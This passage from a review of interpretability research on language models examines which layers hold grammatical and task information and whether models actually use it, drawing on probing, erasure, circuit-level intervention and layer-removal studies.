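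These scores come from the best layer, so they show how much information a model has but not where it is. Much of the grammatical information remains after a large change of task, although the translation and masked-word experiments show that such a change can alter what the upper layers keep.

### Middle layers across architectures

The output's influence should extend beyond linguistic labels to practical tasks. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) used the vectors from every layer for 32 such tasks, including classifying, clustering and ranking texts. The models were BERT, the decoder-only Pythia and Llama 3, and Mamba, which replaces attention with a running state. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

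They did not test encoder-decoder models. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review of work that compares model layers with brain recordings, cites a study of four encoder-decoder models by Aw and Toneva. In that study, the gains in brain alignment never peaked at the final layer.

Skean and colleagues looked for the reason in the geometry of the vectors. One of their measures, prompt entropy, captures how widely the tokens of a text spread out. With one token's vector in each row of $Z$, and $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ as the eigenvalues of $ZZ^{\top}$, it is

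$$S(Z) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

If all the vectors of a 20-token text point in the same direction, the entropy is 0. If they have equal lengths and are all at right angles to one another, it is log 20, or about 3.

In Pythia, the entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers. The drop deepened during training, was larger in bigger models and appeared mainly where a layer adds its output to the residual stream. BERT's entropy stayed high throughout, and Mamba's curve was flatter than Pythia's. Skean and colleagues attribute the drop to autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each item from the ones before it. As evidence, they cite a comparison of five image models. The one that predicts images piece by piece had the same drop and performed best in its middle layers, while the other four improved up to the last layer.

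The image models differ in other ways, so this evidence does not isolate the effect of autoregressive training. A model can also have strong middle layers without the drop, as BERT does. Odonnat and colleagues found that intermediate layers beat the last one in every type of image model they tried when the pictures were simple drawings, which differ greatly from ordinary photographs.

Skean and colleagues also measured two versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had converted to bidirectional attention and then trained further. One had higher entropy than the original and the other had lower, so bidirectional attention does not by itself keep entropy high. Low entropy also does not necessarily mean that information is missing. Li and Subramani could still recover inflection from layers where one or two directions accounted for nearly all the variance.

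### A high-dimensional phase

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) found an expansion in the earlier and middle layers, where Skean and colleagues found compression. They studied five decoder-only models with 32 layers each: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, OLMo 7B, OPT 6.7B and Pythia 6.9B. They took 50,000 sequences of 20 words from each of three collections of text and used the last token's vector to represent each sequence.

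Their measure, intrinsic dimension, is the number of independent directions in which the vectors vary locally. On a flat sheet, the number of neighbours within a distance $r$ grows with $r^2$, and in $d$ dimensions it grows with $r^d$. The distance to a point's $2k$-th nearest neighbour, compared with the distance to its $k$-th, therefore gives a rough estimate:

$$d \approx \frac{\log 2}{\log (r_{2k} / r_k)}$$

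A ratio of 1.41 corresponds to 2 dimensions and a ratio of 1.07 to about 10. Cheng and colleagues used a statistically refined version of this idea and estimated dimensions in the tens, although the vectors have 4,096 components.

In four of the models, the dimension began to rise at about layer 6 or 7 and had mostly fallen by layer 20. In OPT, the peak lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. Untrained models had no peak, and the dimension stayed low at every layer when the text was shuffled. The peak therefore depends on what the model has learned and on the order of the words.

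Probe accuracy changed at about the same depth. From around the start of the peak, sentence length and the presence of particular words became much harder to recover. Word presence later became somewhat easier to recover again, presumably as the models prepared to output a word. Accuracy at detecting swapped neighbouring words, swapped clauses and replaced words generally levelled off within the peak.

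The best evidence that the peak and the levelling-off are linked comes from OPT, where both occur later than in the other models. Models with an earlier peak also tended to predict text better. The rank correlation between the start of the peak and average next-word surprisal (lower means better prediction) was 0.65, but across only 15 combinations of model and text collection. Cheng and colleagues say that showing a causal link will require removing layers or constraining their dimension.

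The expansion and the compression are compatible because the two studies measured different things. Prompt entropy describes the tokens within one text, while intrinsic dimension describes the last tokens of thousands of texts. A layer could make the tokens within each text more similar while the texts still differ from one another along many dimensions.

### Where inside a layer to look

Most of these studies probe a layer's final output, but Odonnat and colleagues probed eight points inside each layer, including the outputs of attention, of the feed-forward step and of the normalization before each. They tested nine Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on 24 text classification tasks in 31 languages. They averaged the token vectors of each text and trained a linear probe on these averages.

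The best depth was between 50% and 70% in all nine models, and 60% on average. It was around 70% in Qwen3 and close to 50% in Llama 3 and Gemma 3. In eight of the nine, the best point within the layer was the second normalization, between attention and the feed-forward step. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, for four of the models.

| Model | Output of last layer | Output at 60% depth | Second normalization at 60% depth | Best point anywhere |
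|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6 | 58.3 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3 1B | 56.6 | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9 | 61.3 | 62.3 | 62.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5 | 62.6 | 64.2 | 64.3 |

Across all nine models, using the output at 60% depth instead of the last layer's output gained only about half a point, while using the second normalization at that depth gained 2.4 points. In Llama 3 1B, comparing only layer outputs would favor the last layer over the one at 60% depth, but the normalized vectors give the opposite result.

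The normalization adds no information. It takes the sum $m$ that leaves the attention step, divides it by its typical size and multiplies each component by a learned factor $g$:

$$n = g \odot \frac{m}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_k m_k^2}}$$

where $d$ is the number of components. Its advantage must therefore lie in how easily a probe can use the vectors. Without it, tokens with very long vectors dominate the average over a text, and a few very large components can dominate the probe's training. The probes had only 8 to 16 examples per class and at most 100 training steps, so a convenient scale may have helped them a good deal. In the experiments on images, where Odonnat and colleagues brought all components to the same scale first, the second normalization was the best point in only 9% of cases.

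The 60% figure also applies mainly to topics and sentiment. One of the 24 tasks asks whether Swedish sentences are grammatically acceptable, and every model scored between 49% and 52% on it at each of the three fixed points in the table. These scores are close to guessing, so they cannot show where the models represent grammar.

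## Does a model use the information at the depth where a probe finds it?

A probe can succeed even if later layers do not use the information it recovers, because its score does not depend on the model's predictions. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes probing, which measures what models encode, from causal analysis, which investigates the mechanisms behind their behaviour.

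A causal test has to change something inside the model and then measure its predictions. Li and Subramani steered inflection, and another experiment removed centroids from DeepSeek-V3. Both changed the models' vectors, but neither measured the words the model would produce.

### Erasing a property from a layer

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, erased linguistic properties from BERT-base and measured how much worse it became at predicting words. They began by training a linear probe for the property. For a property with two labels, the probe's weights $\theta$ define one direction in the vector space, and a projection removes the part of a vector $h$ that lies along it:

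$$h' = \left(I - \frac{\theta\theta^{\top}}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}\right) h$$

A new probe can often still predict the property from other directions, so they trained one on the altered vectors, removed its direction too, and repeated this until a probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. With more than two labels, each round removes several directions.

Removing hundreds of directions from a vector with 768 components does damage regardless of what they encode, so the researchers removed the same number of random directions as a control. The table shows the results at the last layer, in percent. BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before any removal was 94%.

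| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction without random directions | Word prediction without the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Parts of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Parts of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Entity types | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
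| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

BERT clearly relies on parts of speech at this layer, and to a smaller extent on entity types. Phrase boundaries are easy to recover, but removing them does no harm. Across the six properties, the correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal was close to zero. Six properties are too few to show that the two are unrelated in general, so the phrase boundaries are better evidence that a probe can recover a property from a layer even when that property doesn't affect what follows.

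Elazar and colleagues also concluded that dependency labels matter for word prediction. The evidence is weak, because removing 738 random directions reduced accuracy almost as much as removing the dependency-label information. When they hid the word from BERT, accuracy fell to 4.7% in both cases.

Removing part-of-speech information hurt BERT's predictions of some words more than others. With the word hidden, accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. BERT also began to put content words where function words belonged, such as "rotate" in place of "and". The difference in accuracy is plausible because knowing that a missing word is a determiner narrows the candidates to a few, whereas thousands of words are nouns.

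They then erased properties at each layer in turn and let the later layers continue from the altered vectors. When the word was hidden, removing the 12 parts of speech did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although a probe could recover them accurately only towards the last layers. When the word was visible, a probe recovered them with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but removing them did the most damage at layer 11, where the drop was 41 points larger than with the random control. Removing phrase boundaries had some effect in the middle layers when the word was hidden, so BERT may use them there and no longer rely on them in the top layers.

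Elazar and colleagues contrast the effect at layer 11 with the early position of parts of speech in Tenney and colleagues' pipeline. However, the effect of an erasure also depends on how well later layers can recover the erased information. When the word was visible and they erased part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, probe accuracy in later layers was only 6 to 13 points below normal, compared with 17 to 46 points after erasures from higher layers. The later layers can presumably recover a word's part of speech from its neighbours, or from traces that a linear probe misses. An early erasure can therefore have little effect even if BERT normally uses the information at that layer.

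The method can also remove information about other properties that overlap with the target. To check this, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the erased labels back as extra input and retrained the part of the model above the erasure. This restored word prediction for parts of speech and entity types but not for dependency labels, which is another reason to discount the dependency result.

### Where BERT uses grammatical number

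Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, applied the same kind of erasure to a task that requires grammatical number. BERT needs the number of "boy" to correctly prefer "goes" to "go" in "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies". They used sentences from Wikipedia and erased number either at the subject noun or at the blank.

A linear probe could recover a noun's number almost perfectly at every layer of BERT-base. The blank contained no information about number at layer 0, but this information built up over the first seven layers until almost no uncertainty was left.

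Erasing number at the noun hurt agreement only up to layer 8, and erasing it at the blank hurt only after layer 9. Information about number must therefore move from the noun to other positions in the first eight layers. A probe still finds number at the noun in the upper layers, but BERT no longer uses it there to choose the verb, though it may use it for something else, such as predicting the noun itself. Probing at the blank is a much better guide to the depth at which BERT uses number for agreement than probing at the noun, because BERT makes the prediction at the blank.

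Lasri and colleagues also found that BERT encodes number differently for nouns and verbs. Removing the directions found on verbs did no harm at the noun, and removing those found on nouns did no harm at the blank. A probe trained on nouns and verbs together was just as accurate as the separate ones, yet removing its directions had little effect at the blank. So even a nearly perfect probe may rely on directions that the model does not use.

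One experiment tested how information travels from noun to verb by blocking attention over ranges of layers. Blocking it in a single layer had almost no effect. Blocking the blank's direct attention to the noun over many layers lowered accuracy by about 10%, and blocking every token's attention to the noun lowered it by up to 40%, with the largest effect in layers 2 to 8. Most of the information therefore seems to travel through other words in the sentence.

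### Neurons and attention heads behind agreement

In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021), Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues altered single neurons (single components of a layer's vectors) in five sizes of GPT-2, in Transformer-XL, which is also a left-to-right model, and in XLNet. They used 300 sentence openings for each of six structures.

Take the opening "The athlete", which calls for "confuses" rather than "confuse". The researchers recorded the value a neuron $z$ would have if the subject were "athletes", set the neuron to that value while the model processed the original opening, and measured the change in its preference. If $y(u)$ is the probability of the wrong verb form after opening $u$ divided by that of the right one, the neuron's indirect effect is

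$$\mathrm{NIE}(z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{y_{z \leftarrow z_{\text{swapped}}}(u)}{y(u)} - 1\right]$$

An effect of 0 means the neuron makes no difference, and an effect of 1 means the ratio doubles. The figure for each layer is the average effect of the 5% of its neurons with the largest effects.

In GPT-2 and Transformer-XL, the effects grew from the bottom layer to the top when the verb came directly after its subject. When anything separated the two, even one adverb, the effects peaked at layer 0 and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. In XLNet, the effects followed a similar pattern across layers for all structures. Finlayson and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 and Transformer-XL have two mechanisms for agreement and XLNet has one. They also noted that the upper-middle peak matches the depth at which probes find most syntax.

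The two profiles may instead reflect the position from which the model makes its prediction. If the subject is the last word so far, the model predicts the verb from the subject's vector, so changing that vector matters up to the last layer. If an adverb follows, the subject's number has to reach the adverb's position through attention, and after the last attention step, changing the subject's vector can no longer affect the prediction. This would explain why one intervening word is enough to change the profile. It would also fit the XLNet results, since XLNet predicts each word from a separate placeholder and so never from the subject's vector.

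Finlayson and colleagues found that sentences with similar structures tended to rely on the same neurons, most clearly at layer 21 of 24 in GPT-2 Medium. They picked this layer because it best matched their expectations, so the result is better evidence for shared neurons than for their depth. They found no consistent pattern in GPT-2's attention heads.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, studied Gemma 2B, a decoder-only model with 18 layers. They ran it on pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural, and copied activations from one run into the other. In the early layers, copying the subject noun's vector was enough to change the predicted verb. At the position where the model predicts the verb, head 7 in layer 13 had the largest effect of any head.

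This head's output varies mainly along one direction, with singular subjects at one end and plural subjects at the other. A neuron in the same layer's feed-forward step responds to that direction. The neuron raises the scores of plural verbs such as "are" when its value is positive, and of singular verbs such as "is" when its value is negative. Several neurons in later layers behave similarly.

The same head and many of the same later components did this in Spanish. To test whether the direction matters, Ferrando and Costa-jussà took it from English sentences and added it to the head's output on Spanish ones. The predicted Spanish verbs switched from singular to plural, and subtracting the direction switched them from plural to singular, while the model's other top predictions stayed mostly the same. Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B each have a head with the same role, also about three-quarters of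 the way through the layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the English direction completely reversed the Spanish verb preference only for plural subjects.

A probe can thus recover number from a noun's own vector many layers before Gemma uses it to choose a verb. Li and Subramani's flat profiles for inflection in decoder-only models of Gemma's size cannot show this later step, because they come from probes on the inflected word itself.

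Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, extended the comparison to 29 languages and five model families. They prompted the models for a verb's present-tense form after a given pronoun, measured how much each attention head helped restore the right form, and compared the resulting maps between languages. The maps were more alike among the 24 languages whose verbs change with the subject than between those languages and the four whose verbs do not. English resembled the first group more closely in the third person singular, the only present-tense form in which its verbs take an ending.

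The important heads also distributed their attention in similar ways across languages, with a score of about 0.93. But this score compares only three numbers per head, the shares of attention on the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else. In all languages, most of the attention went to everything else. The prompts are also closer to a grammar exercise than to ordinary text, and Gidi and colleagues acknowledge that the same heads may not handle agreement in natural sentences.

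### What an attention head could extract

Most of these experiments concern number, a property with two values. Testing the use of a whole parse tree is harder. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, asked a more limited question, how much of the tree the model's own components could extract from a layer. Attention heads are the only components that compare different words, so they built a probe with exactly the form of an attention head. From the vectors $r_i$ and $r_j$ of two words, it computes a weight

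$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left((K r_i)^{\top} Q r_j\right)}{\sum_{j'} \exp\left((K r_i)^{\top} Q r_{j'}\right)}$$

where $K$ and $Q$ are matrices that the researchers train on annotated trees. The probability of a tree is the product of the weights on its links, divided by the sum of the same product over all possible trees for the sentence.

Pimentel and colleagues estimated that an English sentence in their data contains 31.2 bits of information about its syntax tree. The probe extracted 28.0 bits (90%) from layer 7 of BERT, 27.7 (89%) from layer 7 of ALBERT and 25.5 (82%) from layer 9 of RoBERTa. They summarise this as roughly 85% of all syntactic information. The 31.2-bit total comes from a deep network trained on the same task, so if that network missed some of the information, the true shares are lower. The probe extracted far less from an untrained BERT, and results for Basque, Tamil and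 Turkish were similar to those for English.

With $K$ and $Q$ forced to be equal, which makes the probe resemble the structural probe, it extracted at most 23 bits. Some of the syntax that seemed to be missing in studies with the structural probe may therefore have gone undetected because that probe is symmetric.

They then used the weights of BERT's actual heads in place of the ones they had trained. None closely resembled a syntax tree, though several heads might each track some of the links, as other work partly suggests. The experiment shows that the next layer's heads could extract most of the tree from the middle layers, but not whether they do.

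### Predicting the vectors from the labels

A high probe score also does not show how much of a layer's vectors a property accounts for. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reversed the direction of probing to measure this. Their encoding probe is a linear regression that predicts a model's vectors from linguistic features. They fitted it once with all the features and once without a feature set $F$, and took the rise in unexplained variance (UV) as the contribution of $F$:

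$$C_F = \mathrm{UV}(\text{all features except } F) - \mathrm{UV}(\text{all features})$$

For BERT-base, the syntactic features were each word's part of speech, dependency label, depth in the parse tree and position, plus the tree's total depth and the sentence's length. The lexical features were the word's fastText vector. At every layer, removing either set raised the unexplained variance, and removing the lexical features raised it more. BERT's vectors therefore encode some syntactic information that cannot be predicted from the word's identity alone. The larger effect of the lexical features is harder to interpret, because a fastText vector contains more information than a few grammatical labels, and Shen and colleagues warn that this affects the ranking.

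The gap between the two directions of probing was widest in a speech model fine-tuned to identify speakers. An ordinary probe could still recognise speech sounds from the model's top layers with non-trivial accuracy, but phonetic features explained almost none of the variance in those layers.

Shen and colleagues did not intervene in the models, so their results do not show that the models use the information either. A small share of the variance can matter a great deal. For example, in Gemma 2B, one direction in the output of one head was enough to switch the verb between singular and plural.

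### Removing and swapping whole layers

If a model processed language in strict stages, each layer would need the finished output of the one before, so removing a layer or swapping it with its neighbour should ruin the model's predictions. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested this on GPT-2 and Pythia models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They removed each layer in turn, so that the residual stream skipped it, and separately swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. Without retraining the altered models, they compared their predictions with those of the intact models on a million tokens of text.

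When a layer was removed or two neighbouring layers were swapped, the models generally kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy, and models with more layers were more robust. Removing or swapping the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two layers in Pythia, though the same swap did little harm in GPT-2. Among the middle layers, swapping two neighbours did less damage than removing one layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had also found that only the first layer was crucial.

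These results are evidence against a pipeline in which each layer performs its own indispensable step, but they do not rule out broader stages. If several neighbouring layers contribute to the same kind of processing, swapping two of them would not change the order of the stages. The residual stream also limits the damage, because a swapped layer still receives the output of the layers below the pair.

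Lad and colleagues in fact propose four stages, based on these experiments and on other measurements:

| Proposed stage | Depth | What the layers do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First layers | Combine word pieces and names into units | Attention goes mostly to nearby tokens; removing the first layer is catastrophic |
| Feature engineering | Up to about the middle | Build features from context | The logit lens shows little progress towards the next word; other studies find rising probe accuracy |
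| Prediction ensembling | From about the middle | Turn features into candidate next words | Neurons that promote particular words become common, peaking at about 85% depth |
| Residual sharpening | Last layers | Remove what no longer helps | Neurons that suppress particular words are most common here |

Lad and colleagues describe the evidence as tentative and the boundaries between stages as fuzzy, with more than one stage possible at the same time. The second stage covers most of what linguistic probes measure. They take its order, from shallow syntax to richer meaning, from other people's work and did not test it when they removed and swapped layers.

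Average accuracy on the next word can also hide serious damage, since many words are easy to predict. *Llama SLayer 8B* (2024) reports that models scored zero on a school mathematics test and a programming test after layers were deleted or inserted. On two multiple-choice tests, removing shallow layers from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B did the most harm. A model missing some layers can thus continue ordinary text fairly well and still lose abilities that depend on many correct steps in a row.

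In all these experiments, the layer where an intervention has the largest effect is not necessarily where the model does the relevant computation. Hase and colleagues found this for facts, which they could often edit at layers where tracing had shown little effect.

### Probes and prompts on the same task

Researchers can also test whether a model can use what a probe recovers by prompting it. McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) did this for two kinds of analogy in *When Models Know More Than They Say*. A model has to find stories that illustrate the same proverb in one task, and phrases with parallel structure in Augustine's Latin sermons, such as "health might be wounded, life might die", in the other. Each item has a list of candidates to rank. The score, mean average precision, is 1 if all the correct candidates come first.

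| | Stories | Parallel phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama 3.2 1B | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, prompted | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Distance between the phrases alone | – | 0.98 |

For parallel phrases, the probe did five times as well as the prompted Llama model. Probes on the lowest layers scored about 0.74, and those on layers 8 and 9 of 16 scored highest, at 0.93 to 0.94. McGovern and colleagues conclude that Llama encodes the parallels but cannot use them when it follows instructions.

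The last row of the table undermines this conclusion. Parallel phrases are usually close together, and ranking the candidates by distance alone beat the probe. Adding the model's vectors to the distance did not meaningfully improve the ranking. The probe may therefore have learned to detect which phrases were near each other. The prompts removed that cue by shuffling the candidates. GPT-5.2's score shows that a model can solve the task from a prompt, but not that Llama's vectors contain the solution.

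On the stories, the probe and the prompt give matching scores, which McGovern and colleagues take as support for probing. But when prompted, Llama ranked a correct story above an incorrect one only 49% of the time, no better than guessing, so the scores may match only because neither method found much. A fairer comparison would give the probe and the prompt the same candidates, choose incorrect phrases that are as close to the original as the correct ones, and include worked examples in the prompt, since the probe learns from labelled data.
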